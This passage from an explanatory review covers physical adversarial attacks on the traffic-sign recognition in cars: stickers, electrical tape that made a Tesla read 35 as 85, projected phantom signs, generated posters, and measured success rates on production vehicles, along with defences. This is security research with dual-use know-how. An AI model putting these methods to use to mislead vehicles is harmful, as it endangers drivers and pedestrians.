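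The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguished 17 types of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German benchmark of 2011, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it classified 95.7% of its test images correctly. For the stationary test, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving test, they fixed a phone to a car, started recording about 75 metres before the sign, drove past at no more than 20 mph (32 km/h) and classified every tenth frame.

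| Alteration | Network | Wrong answer sought | Success, stationary | Success, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

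The 80% in the last row represents 12 of only 15 photographs, one from each position. Some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The network classified every photograph of the unaltered sign correctly, so the stickers were responsible for the errors. Taking a majority vote across several frames would not have helped, because most of them were misclassified in the same way.

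The results are good evidence that one set of stickers can fool a known classifier over a range of views. They are much weaker evidence of how a car would respond, because Eykholt and colleagues had complete knowledge of both networks and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it.

### Can stickers fool a detector?

The hand-cropping became the centre of the dispute. The critics' paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), tested two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop sign in every picture and, in the videos, found altered signs about as well as genuine ones.

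Lu and colleagues gave several reasons for the difference. A sign that a person has cropped neatly and scaled to a standard size looks much the same from 5 metres as from 15, so the cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The classifiers also worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker needs to change fewer pixels than in the larger areas that YOLO examines. A detector has to find the sign and seldom draws its box exactly. Scoring usually accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a pattern would have to keep working as its position in the box shifted. A detector also receives the sign's surroundings, such as the post and the junction.

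Lu and colleagues also raised a more theoretical puzzle. Adversarial images must be rare among natural ones, or a network could not do well on ordinary test pictures. It is therefore hard to explain why the same pattern would fool the network from every angle and distance. Perhaps training on many views of each sign also teaches the network to make the same mistake from many views, but they thought it simpler to assume that the cropping had removed the differences between the views.

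The argument about cropping was partly right, since inexact cropping weakens the attack but does not stop it. When the sticker team cropped the pictures more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the share classified as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% on average for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, LISA-CNN still misclassified 90% of the pictures and GTSRB-CNN misclassified all of them.

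A fuller reply required an attack on a detector. In December 2017, the sticker team published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which extended their method to YOLO. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that YOLO v2 missed a stop sign with two stickers on it in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and in 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). With a poster over the whole sign, the outdoor miss rate was 72.5%. The team also made a patch that caused YOLO v2 to detect stop signs where there were none.

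By then the critics, Lu and colleagues, had also changed their minds. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), also from December 2017, they claimed to have made the first examples of this kind. Their earlier finding still holds for the original stickers, which the sticker team had computed for a classifier. The stickers that fooled YOLO v2 were new ones, computed for that detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which describes a different attack, repeated that the original stickers did not fool the leading detectors.

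Distance and angle make an attack harder but do not rule it out. They still mattered in the outdoor test, where YOLO v2 found the sign in 84 of the 230 frames, because a car that remembers a sign needs to detect it only once. Wang and colleagues later reproduced the attack with a similar success rate of 60.5%, although most of the published attacks they tried on production cars had no effect.

### A strip of tape and a Tesla

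McAfee, a computer security company, began by repeating the sticker experiments with a webcam and its own classifier. Its researchers made the classifier mistake a stop sign for an "added lane" sign. They then turned to speed-limit signs because, in their view, cars of the time did not yet act on stop signs automatically. Stickers on a 35 mph sign made the classifier output 45, and the same alteration fooled three well-known image networks.

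The researchers next tested a commercial product, the camera system that the 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X used to read speed limits. It came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology, and was built around Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. When the researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign, the car displayed 85. They then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, and found that they needed only a strip of black electrical tape about two inches (5 cm) long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

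The false limit could also change the car's speed. Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the recognised limit if the driver pulled the control lever twice in quick succession. When the driver did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph (137 km/h), and he braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* stated that both models sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee did not report that increase. The difference between the real and false limits was 50 mph.

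McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019 and published its results in February 2020. McAfee said both companies were grateful for the research but announced no plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye replied that newer versions of its camera already handled such cases. McAfee tried the tape on one 2020 vehicle with the latest camera and could not fool it, but called this testing very limited. Newer Teslas no longer had Mobileye cameras, and at the time they did not appear to read signs at all. The problem therefore affected older cars still on the road. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that McAfee did not consider it a serious risk to motorists.

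McAfee presented the test as a successful transfer of an attack from a network it could inspect to one it could not. The four stickers fit that description, since the team had designed them for the webcam classifier. The tape fits it less well, because it makes a 3 look more like an 8, which could mislead almost any system that reads digits by their shape, including the hand-programmed ones of the 1990s. The stickers may have worked on the Tesla for the same reason, and the test can't distinguish this explanation from transfer. The car is vulnerable either way, but if the digits' shape is the explanation, an attacker doesn't need machine learning.

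A map that gave the road's limit as 35 mph could have caught the error, if the software gave the map enough weight relative to the camera. Checking the reading against a list of valid speed limits would not have helped, because a toll road in Texas has a real limit of 85 mph.

### Signs made of light

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed cars pictures of signs and people instead of putting stickers or tape on real signs. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) They call such a picture a phantom, meaning an image without depth that a car treats as a real object. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's own hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not control the car.

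In one experiment, a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h) braked to 14 mph when researchers projected the figure of a pedestrian onto a closed road. *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment, in which a television screen played a fast-food advertisement with a stop sign in one corner for 500 milliseconds. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, stopped the car in the middle of the road. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* reports that when a drone projected a false speed limit onto a building, a Mobileye unit in a Renault alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h.

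How briefly can a phantom appear and still work? The researchers made 24 videos in which a stop sign lasted from one frame, or about 41 milliseconds, to a full second. They projected these onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, an article from another security company, gives thresholds of about 400 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. At 60 km/h a car covers nearly 7 metres in the longer time and about 2 metres in the shorter. (The researchers' website gives 125 milliseconds for the stop sign that halted the Tesla, but their paper on that experiment says 500, so the website probably mixes up the two systems.)

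The conditions in these tests favoured the phantom. A white screen two metres away fills much of the picture, and the television stood in the road, where a driver would have had to avoid it anyway. A billboard beside a road would be larger but also further away and at an angle. The experiments prove that both products treated flat images as real, but they did not measure how often a car in ordinary traffic would do so.

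The stop sign in the advertisement was a recognisable picture, not an adversarial example like the stickers, and the network classified it correctly. The mistake was to treat the picture as a sign that applied to the road. Most networks learn from photographs of real signs and never have to distinguish them from projections. For this reason, Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms are not bugs that a programmer could fix with an extra line of code.

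The Model X also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but they did not prevent the error. Neither could have detected a solid body where the projected pedestrian appeared, yet the car braked. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla preferred to be "better safe than sorry". That would be reasonable, since a car that ignored every pedestrian detected only by the camera might run over a real one. The extra sensors are even less useful for signs, because radar can't read a number and a real sign is flat, just like a projected one.

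The team therefore proposed a check that uses only the camera. After the detector finds a sign, four small networks examine different properties of it:

- Context: does a sign belong in this place? This network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out.
- Surface: does the sign look like painted metal, or do bricks or leaves show through?
- Light: is the sign unusually bright or unevenly lit?
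- Depth: as the car moves, do the parts of the scene shift between frames as they would for a sign standing in front of its background?

A fifth network combines the results and classifies the sign as real or phantom. *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that the check, called GhostBusters, caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. Using four networks also makes the check harder to attack. A projection onto a smooth wall might pass the surface network, but another network could reject it because a stop sign doesn't belong in the middle of a wall.

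The zero should be read with caution, because rejecting a real stop sign would have the same effect as a hiding attack. The test set contained 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, or one sign in 1,700, and a car passes that many signs fairly quickly. The phantoms in the test were projected onto nine surfaces and filmed from a car. A stop sign on a bright electronic billboard in daylight, much like the one that stopped the Tesla, may be harder to detect as a phantom, because the surface is smooth and billboards normally emit light.

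### Patches along the edge

Later work on printed attacks has put more effort into hiding the alteration from people. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that most patches cover the number or arrow on a sign, which is where drivers look. Their attack changes only a band along the sign's edge.

Ji and colleagues first use software to trace the sign's outline and produce a mask that follows the rim. A neural network then generates the pattern inside the mask. RP2 penalised large changes, but a small change in the wrong colour can still stand out, so they instead train the network to match the sign's colours, texture, and balance of fine and coarse detail while still fooling the classifier. They tested four network architectures and photographed printed signs from various distances and angles. The best success rate was 90%.

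It is a little surprising that altering the rim is enough to make a network misclassify the sign, since the number that tells a person what the sign means remains intact. But a network uses whatever pixels helped during training, not only those of the number, and a sign's coloured border is a reliable clue to its type.

The 90% is a maximum, not an average, and comes from the kind of test that Lu and colleagues criticised in 2017. Ji and colleagues treat sign recognition as image classification, so their results don't show how an attack on the rim would affect a detector. It might work even better, because a detector has to find the edge of the sign to draw its box, or it might fail because the box shifts. When a sign is 17 pixels wide in the image, a rim a tenth of its width is less than two pixels wide, so the attack would probably not work until the car was much closer.

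### Required knowledge and visibility

The attacks differ greatly in how much an attacker has to find out beforehand, and in what a person driving past could see.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What a driver could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | The structure and weights of the network | Black and white blocks that resemble graffiti |
| Tape on a speed limit | Nothing about the network, but McAfee had cars on which to try different versions | A 3 with a long middle bar |
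| Phantom sign | Nothing about the network; roughly how long the image must last | A sign that appears for half a second on a wall or screen |
| Patch along the edge | A network to train against, either the target or a similar one | A slightly odd border |

Keeping the network secret protects a car against the stickers better than against the tape or the phantom. Eykholt and colleagues justified their white-box tests partly by assuming that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's model closely enough, which is still not possible in general. But secrecy helps little if the attack relies on the resemblance between a 3 and an 8, or on the car's failure to distinguish a sign from a picture of one. To counter those attacks, the car needs to compare the sign with its map or run a check such as GhostBusters.

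Visibility is harder to judge because none of the success rates measure it. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that people are used to graffiti and ignore it. McAfee says that many people who saw the taped sign did not realise it had been altered, but this is anecdotal. A person who notices stickers on a stop sign can still recognise the sign, and will stop if they are driving the car themselves. A driver who glances at the taped sign will probably still read 35, so the 85 on the display will look wrong. A phantom that lasts half a second may be gone before the driver looks up, leaving them unable to see why the car braked.

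In McAfee's test, the driver knew about the tape and was ready to brake. An ordinary driver would first have to notice the acceleration, then decide that the car was wrong. A car that sped up at 3 m/s², the rate European rules allow for slowing down, would gain about 20 km/h in two seconds. Cruise control usually accelerates more gently, which gives an attentive driver enough time to brake but does little to protect one who is looking at a phone.

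## Testing published attacks on four cars on sale

McAfee's tape fooled a Tesla with a 2016 camera but not the one newer car the company tested. Such tests cover one car at a time, and most researchers had tested their attacks only on detectors they had downloaded or trained themselves, never on a car. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three published attacks on four production cars, in what they call the first large-scale measurement of its kind. They presented the results in early 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

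The team tried 30 combinations, and only 2 worked. While looking for the reason, they found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory, which changes what the success rates in earlier studies mean for a real car.

### Three attacks, four cars

The team picked three hiding attacks that had already worked, as physical prints, on detectors that the attacks' designers had not inspected, because these seemed most likely to work on a car. They were RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2019; and FTE, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022 and which had also fooled a commercial car. No code was available, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers.

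For these black-box transfer attacks, the team designed the patterns on two surrogate models that stood in for the cars' own. They used a one-stage detector, YOLO v5, and a two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, in case the cars' detectors resembled one more than the other. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented the cars, which were from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep the carmakers anonymous, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models, only four of which they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to attack. The team tried three attacks on each function, with two surrogates per attack, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

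The researchers drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the signs positioned as US traffic law requires. They started each run about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit there.

The team also had to define a successful attack, because a production car does not show what its detector outputs for each frame. C2, C3 and C4 display a new speed limit only when the car is halfway past the sign, where the limit starts to apply, but a car has to display a stop sign before reaching it. The team therefore counted an attack as a system-level success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Most earlier studies had instead measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

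### Two successes in thirty

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. With the altered signs, the attacks succeeded in the following number of runs:

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
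| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks succeeded on models they were not designed on at an average rate of 51.6% (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). The attacks also ranked differently on the cars. FTE, which had the highest rate in the original papers, failed in all 30 of its runs, while RP2, which had the lowest, fooled C2 every time when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN.

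FTE may have failed partly because of how Wang and colleagues rebuilt it. When they tried their version on six research detectors, it worked in only 35.7% of frames. Their copy may have been weaker than the original, but this result doesn't prove it, because their targets differed from those in the original paper.

Each combination was tested in only three runs, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three equally often. The zeros in the table are much stronger evidence when taken together. If every combination had worked 51.6% of the time, we would expect only three or four of the 30 to fail all three runs, but 28 did.

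C2 does have a weakness, but only in one of its two functions. It recognised the altered speed limit in all 18 runs. The team suggests the carmaker may have tuned accuracy more for some types of sign than for others. They reported the problem to the manufacturer, but the car is anonymised, so owners can't find out whether they have it.

The university's press release was less careful, saying that stickers on stop or speed-limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles (UC Irvine, 2025). But in the tests on cars, the attacks failed in all 54 runs with altered speed-limit signs, and the five models on the list are ordinary cars that need a driver.

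Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they added up the sales of all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and so assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system.

### A sign shown for one second

The attacks did much worse on the cars than on research models. The team suspected that the cars do something with a detected sign that a detector alone does not. To test this, they held up an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds while the car stood still, hid it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

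If C2 had kept a stop sign in memory, the symbol would stay on the display until the car had passed the sign's location. A speed limit in memory would appear on the display at that location, even though the sign was no longer there.

C2, C3 and C4 did this in every run, even when the sign had been visible for one second and then out of sight for 60. C1 never did. Ordinary tracking lasts three seconds at most, so it can't explain a memory of a minute. The three cars evidently store the sign's type and position and delete the entry only after driving past, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

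This design is sensible for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign just before the junction and the car still needs to warn the driver. But it also means that the car needs only one clear view of a sign, which makes some attacks harder and others easier.

An attack that succeeds in 50% of frames may always fail or always succeed against a car with memory, depending on the type of attack. Suppose that it never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. If it is a hiding attack, the car detects the sign in the far half, stores it and displays it correctly, so the attack fails every time. If it is an appearing attack, the car detects the false sign in the near half and stores it, so the attack succeeds every time.

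### Two measures for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas, so that researchers without a car can estimate system-level success from their results on frames. Let $d$ be the distance from which the car can detect an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time for which the car must detect a sign in order to store it. In the time $t$, the car travels $vt$ metres. The approach therefore contains

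$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

stretches of road, and each one gives the car a separate chance to store the sign. The paper calls them spatial memorization segments.

A hiding attack has to succeed in all $m$ segments. If $f_j$ is an attack's success rate in segment $j$, a hiding attack's overall chance of success is $f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_m$. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment. It fails only if it fails in every segment, so its overall chance of success is $1 - (1 - f_1) \times (1 - f_2) \times \dots \times (1 - f_m)$.

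Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges of distance, such as every five metres, and these rarely match the segments. If there are $n$ ranges of equal length, each one contains $m/n$ segments, and the formulas use the rate measured for that range in all of them. Each measured rate $f_i$ is therefore raised to the power $m/n$, which equals $d/(nvt)$:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

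HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack.

Take a sign that is in view for five seconds and a car that needs one second to store it, so that there are five segments. If an attack works in 80% of frames in each of them, then

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.9997$$

The hiding attack succeeds on about a third of approaches and the appearing attack on nearly all. The difference is largest at a frame-level rate of 50%, where, with five segments, hiding succeeds on 3% of approaches and appearing on 97%. When the frame-level rates are equal, hiding can never succeed more often than appearing, because it has to work in every segment, while appearing has to work in only one.

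The products are correct only if the segments are independent of each other. Often they aren't, because the same sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach, and a network that misses the sign at 20 metres will probably miss it at 18. If the segments always succeeded or failed together, the 80% attack would hide the sign on 80% of approaches, not 33%, and the appearing attack would also drop to 80%. The two measures therefore exaggerate the difference between hiding and appearing, and the true success rates probably lie between these two cases.

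They also treat the share of a segment's frames in which an attack fools the detector as the probability that the attack succeeds there. But if the car stores a sign only after detecting it in most frames over a full second, an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames would nearly always work. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the carmaker's rule for storing signs, and the memory experiment shows only that one second of clear view is enough for the car to store one.

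### What the published success rates come to

The team used these formulas to re-evaluate the three hiding attacks. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and first tested each attack on the detector its designers had targeted. The SysHA values are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. The team then repeated the comparison with transfer attacks on six other research detectors.

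| Attack | Known detector, by frames | Known detector, SysHA | Other detectors, by frames | Other detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, RP2 and FTE rarely hide the sign for a whole approach. RP2 hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the detector would find the sign by that point.

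SysHA understates the danger of attacks on stop signs. If the sign appears on the display 8 metres before the junction, the attempt counts as a failed attack under SysHA. But a car at 30 mph needs about 11 metres to stop even under hard braking at 8 m/s², without counting the driver's reaction time, so a driver who relied on the display would enter the junction. The measure is fairer for speed limits, because the car does not display the new limit until it reaches the sign anyway.

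SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On a detector that the attacker knows, hiding works in 87.1% of frames and appearing in 29.1%. The order reverses when success is measured over the whole approach, with 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. In transfer attacks, the two are fairly close when measured by frame, at 38.9% for hiding and 31.7% for appearing, but over the whole approach the rates are 12.4% and 64.2%.

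Which improvements to an attack are worthwhile also depends on how success is measured. SIB introduced a nested pattern, in which one part of the poster works at long distances and another at short ones. Adding this pattern to an appearing version of RP2 raised the success rate measured by frames from 67.6% to 82.8%. Measured over the whole approach, the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked in every frame between 5 and 10 metres.

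### How much does memory explain?

The average SysHA for transfer attacks is 12.6%, far below the 51.6% in the original papers and not far above the 6.67% on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the poor results. However, the 12.6% covers only stop signs, so the comparison with the cars is loose. For stop signs alone, the success rate on the cars was 16.7% (2 of 12 combinations).

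C1 is a more serious problem for the explanation that memory protected the cars. It has no such memory, yet it displayed the altered stop sign in all 18 runs. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have the memory. Four cars are too few to show a pattern, but something other than memory must have protected C1, and it may have protected C3 and C4 as well.

The explanation is unknown because the systems are closed. A production network may have been trained on many more pictures of damaged and dirty signs than a research detector, or its camera may deliver sharper images. A stored map is an unlikely explanation, because the team had put up the signs on the roof of a car park, where no map would have listed them.

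The low speed also distorted the test. By the team's own formula, a slower car passes through more segments and has more chances to store the sign. Take a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of one second and an attack that works in 80% of frames. At 5 mph (2.24 m/s) and at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the results are

$$m = \frac{30}{2.24 \times 1} \approx 13.4, \qquad \mathrm{SysHA} = 0.8^{13.4} \approx 5\%$$

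$$m = \frac{30}{13.4 \times 1} \approx 2.24, \qquad \mathrm{SysHA} = 0.8^{2.24} \approx 61\%$$

The same altered sign would go undetected on about one approach in 20 at 5 mph, the speed of the test, and on three in five at 30 mph, an ordinary urban speed. To succeed on even half of approaches, an attack would have to work in 95% of frames at 5 mph, compared with 73% at 30 mph. The researchers had good reason to drive slowly on a roof, but some combinations that failed there might have succeeded on a street.

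This applies only to the three cars with memory, so it does not explain C1 either. It makes the two successes on C2 more impressive. If an attack worked on every car at the average rates the team measured on research detectors, the formula would give it about a two-in-a-million chance of succeeding at 5 mph. On C2, two attacks succeeded three times out of three, so they must have hidden the stop sign at nearly every distance, far more often than the averages suggest. An attack that does nothing to most cars but works almost perfectly on one would still have a low average.

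The most obvious way for a carmaker to adjust the memory is to change the storage time, but this makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, a car that stores a sign after a quarter of a second has about nine segments, and one that waits a full second has just over two.

| Storage time | Hiding attack that works in 80% of frames | Appearing attack that works in 30% of frames |
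|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 14% | 96% |
| 1 second | 61% | 55% |

A car that stores signs quickly rarely misses a real one, but it also stores nearly every false one. If the car waits longer before storing a sign, false signs are less likely to get through, but real ones are easier to hide. To reduce both risks, the carmaker would need an additional check on whether the sign is real.

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so their claim that these attacks are easier is based on the formulas and on tests of research detectors. They also did not test attacks that make a car misread one speed limit as another, as McAfee's tape did.

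### A false sign that people do not recognise

Nassi and colleagues had already made production cars detect false signs, but people could also recognise their phantoms as signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on two commercial systems. Two members of this team had also worked on the study of the four cars, so this was not an independent check.

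DiffSign is meant to produce pictures that a detector classifies as traffic signs but people take for logos or graffiti. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without drivers and the police recognising it, as they would if the attacker put up a stop sign.

Earlier methods adjusted a poster pixel by pixel, which left conspicuous noise. DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, a network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The description keeps some features of the sign and replaces others, for example by asking for a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. The method then searches for a picture that minimises

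$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

$L_d$, the detection loss, is high when the detector's confidence in the false sign is below its cutoff. $L_s$, the similarity loss, is high when the picture does not match the new part of the description. CLIP, a separate network that scores how well a picture matches a text, supplies this value. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses.

Both loss terms are necessary. When Ma and colleagues left out the detection loss, the success rate for stop signs in a computer simulation fell to 0.9%. Without the similarity loss it was still 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", so people could recognise them. The method also works less well from a description alone when the sign is rare in the text-to-image model's training data. For a Chinese 5 km/h sign, it succeeded in only 14.6% of cases this way, but in 82.5% when it started with a picture of the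 real sign and altered it.

The team printed the results as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from various angles and up to 30 metres away. On average, YOLO v5 detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The posters also transferred well to six other detectors, which detected the false stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames in daylight. In a simulation with eight detectors, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for SIB. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any other.

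The team tested one car with the 5 km/h sign and the other with a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the poster either straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past it ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the display for the false sign. After each pass, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was empty, so that a sign stored during one run could not count as a success in the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of the passes.

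### Are appearing attacks easier?

The difference between 97% and 6.67% is in the direction the formulas predict. But memory may not be the reason, because the two studies differ in almost everything else, including the attack, the signs and possibly the cars.

In sunlight, the 5 km/h poster fooled YOLO v5 in nearly 98% of frames. If the car's own detector responded similarly, the poster would have worked even if the car had no memory. A better test would use a weak appearing attack, such as the SIB version that transfers in 31.7% of frames, on cars with and without memory. If the formulas are right, the attack should succeed on well over half of the approaches by cars like C2 at normal speed, and noticeably less often on a car like C1.

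DiffSign's posters may also transfer well because they resemble signs more than SIB's do. Ma and colleagues removed one feature of the stop sign at a time and compared how often a detector and 100 people still recognised it:

| Feature removed | Detector recognised it | People recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

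People recognise a stop sign mostly by its text, while the detector depends more on shape and colour. A picture with the right outline and a lot of red could therefore fool almost any network that has learned to find stop signs, much as a lengthened bar in a 3 could fool almost any system that reads digits. The detector still recognised a stop sign in 54% of cases with all four features removed, so resemblance isn't the whole explanation. The researchers say they do not fully understand why their posters transfer so well.

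It is less certain whether drivers would notice the posters. Only 21% of 121 participants thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so most people would apparently find it odd. That is a weaker disguise than looking like an ordinary advertisement.

Showing a false sign on the display also does not necessarily make a car brake. Ma and colleagues tested this effect only in a driving simulator, using the false stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign but in none with SIB, because it detected SIB's poster too late for it to affect the driving. SysAA counts a detection at any distance as a success, so it can overstate an appearing attack's effect on the car's movement. On a real motorway, a false 5 km/h limit would matter most in a car whose cruise control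 adopts the recognised limit without the driver's confirmation. Comparing the limit with map data could expose it fairly easily, because no motorway has a permanent limit of 5 km/h. A false "Children Crossing" sign is harder to rule out with a map, but it would probably only make the driver slow down.

Ma and colleagues tried three defences that look for suspicious patches, and none solved the problem. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but DiffSign succeeded in 83% of cases. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, which is worse for the driver than the attack. With SAC, the attack succeeded in 58% of cases. ContraNet, a different kind of defence, checks whether the meaning of a picture agrees with the class the network assigned to it. It detected the posters without text but missed those with text,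 even text that people might not be able to read. The researchers therefore suggest training detectors to pay more attention to the text on a sign. An attacker would then have to put legible text on the poster, which would make people more likely to recognise it as a fake sign.

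## How a car finds a space and parks itself

Unlike most sign-recognition systems, a parking system moves the car based on what it perceives, though at little more than walking pace. It has to find a space, check that the space is free, plan a path into it and correct that path on the way. Early systems did this with distance measurements and geometry. Newer ones use neural networks for the first two steps, and some research systems use a single network for the whole task, from processing camera images to controlling the pedals.

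### Measuring a gap with sound

Toyota put the first production self-parking system on sale in Japan in 2003. *Computer Vision in Automated Parking Systems* (Heimberger, Horgan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first generation as semi-automated, using ultrasonic sensors or radar. The paper is by engineers at Valeo, which supplies parking systems to carmakers.

*From a Competition for Self-Driving Miniature Cars to a Standardized Experimental Platform* (2014) describes a simple form of the ultrasonic method. A model car drives past a row of obstacles and measures the distance to them. The distance jumps up where a gap begins and drops where it ends, and the odometer gives the gap's length. If the gap is too short, the car drives on. Otherwise it stops, moves forward a little, and reverses with the wheels turned fully to the right. When its centre is halfway into the gap, it turns the wheels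 fully to the left and slows to a stop.

No part of this program learns from data, and its errors are easy to calculate. The model car's sensor takes a reading every 70 milliseconds. A full-size car with the same sensor would travel 19 cm between readings at 10 km/h, so it could misplace either end of the gap by that much.

How long does the gap have to be? It is easier to work this out for a car leaving the space, and *Automatic parking planning control method based on improved A\* algorithm* (2024) likewise plans the way out and then reverses it. Suppose a car is 4.4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and its front bumper is 3.6 metres ahead of the rear axle. With the wheels fully turned, it circles a point level with the rear axle and 4.8 metres from its kerb side. Its front corner on the kerb side then moves along a circle with a radius of $\sqrt{4.8^2 + 3.6^2} = 6$ metres. To clear an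 equally wide car parked in front, it needs a free distance ahead of

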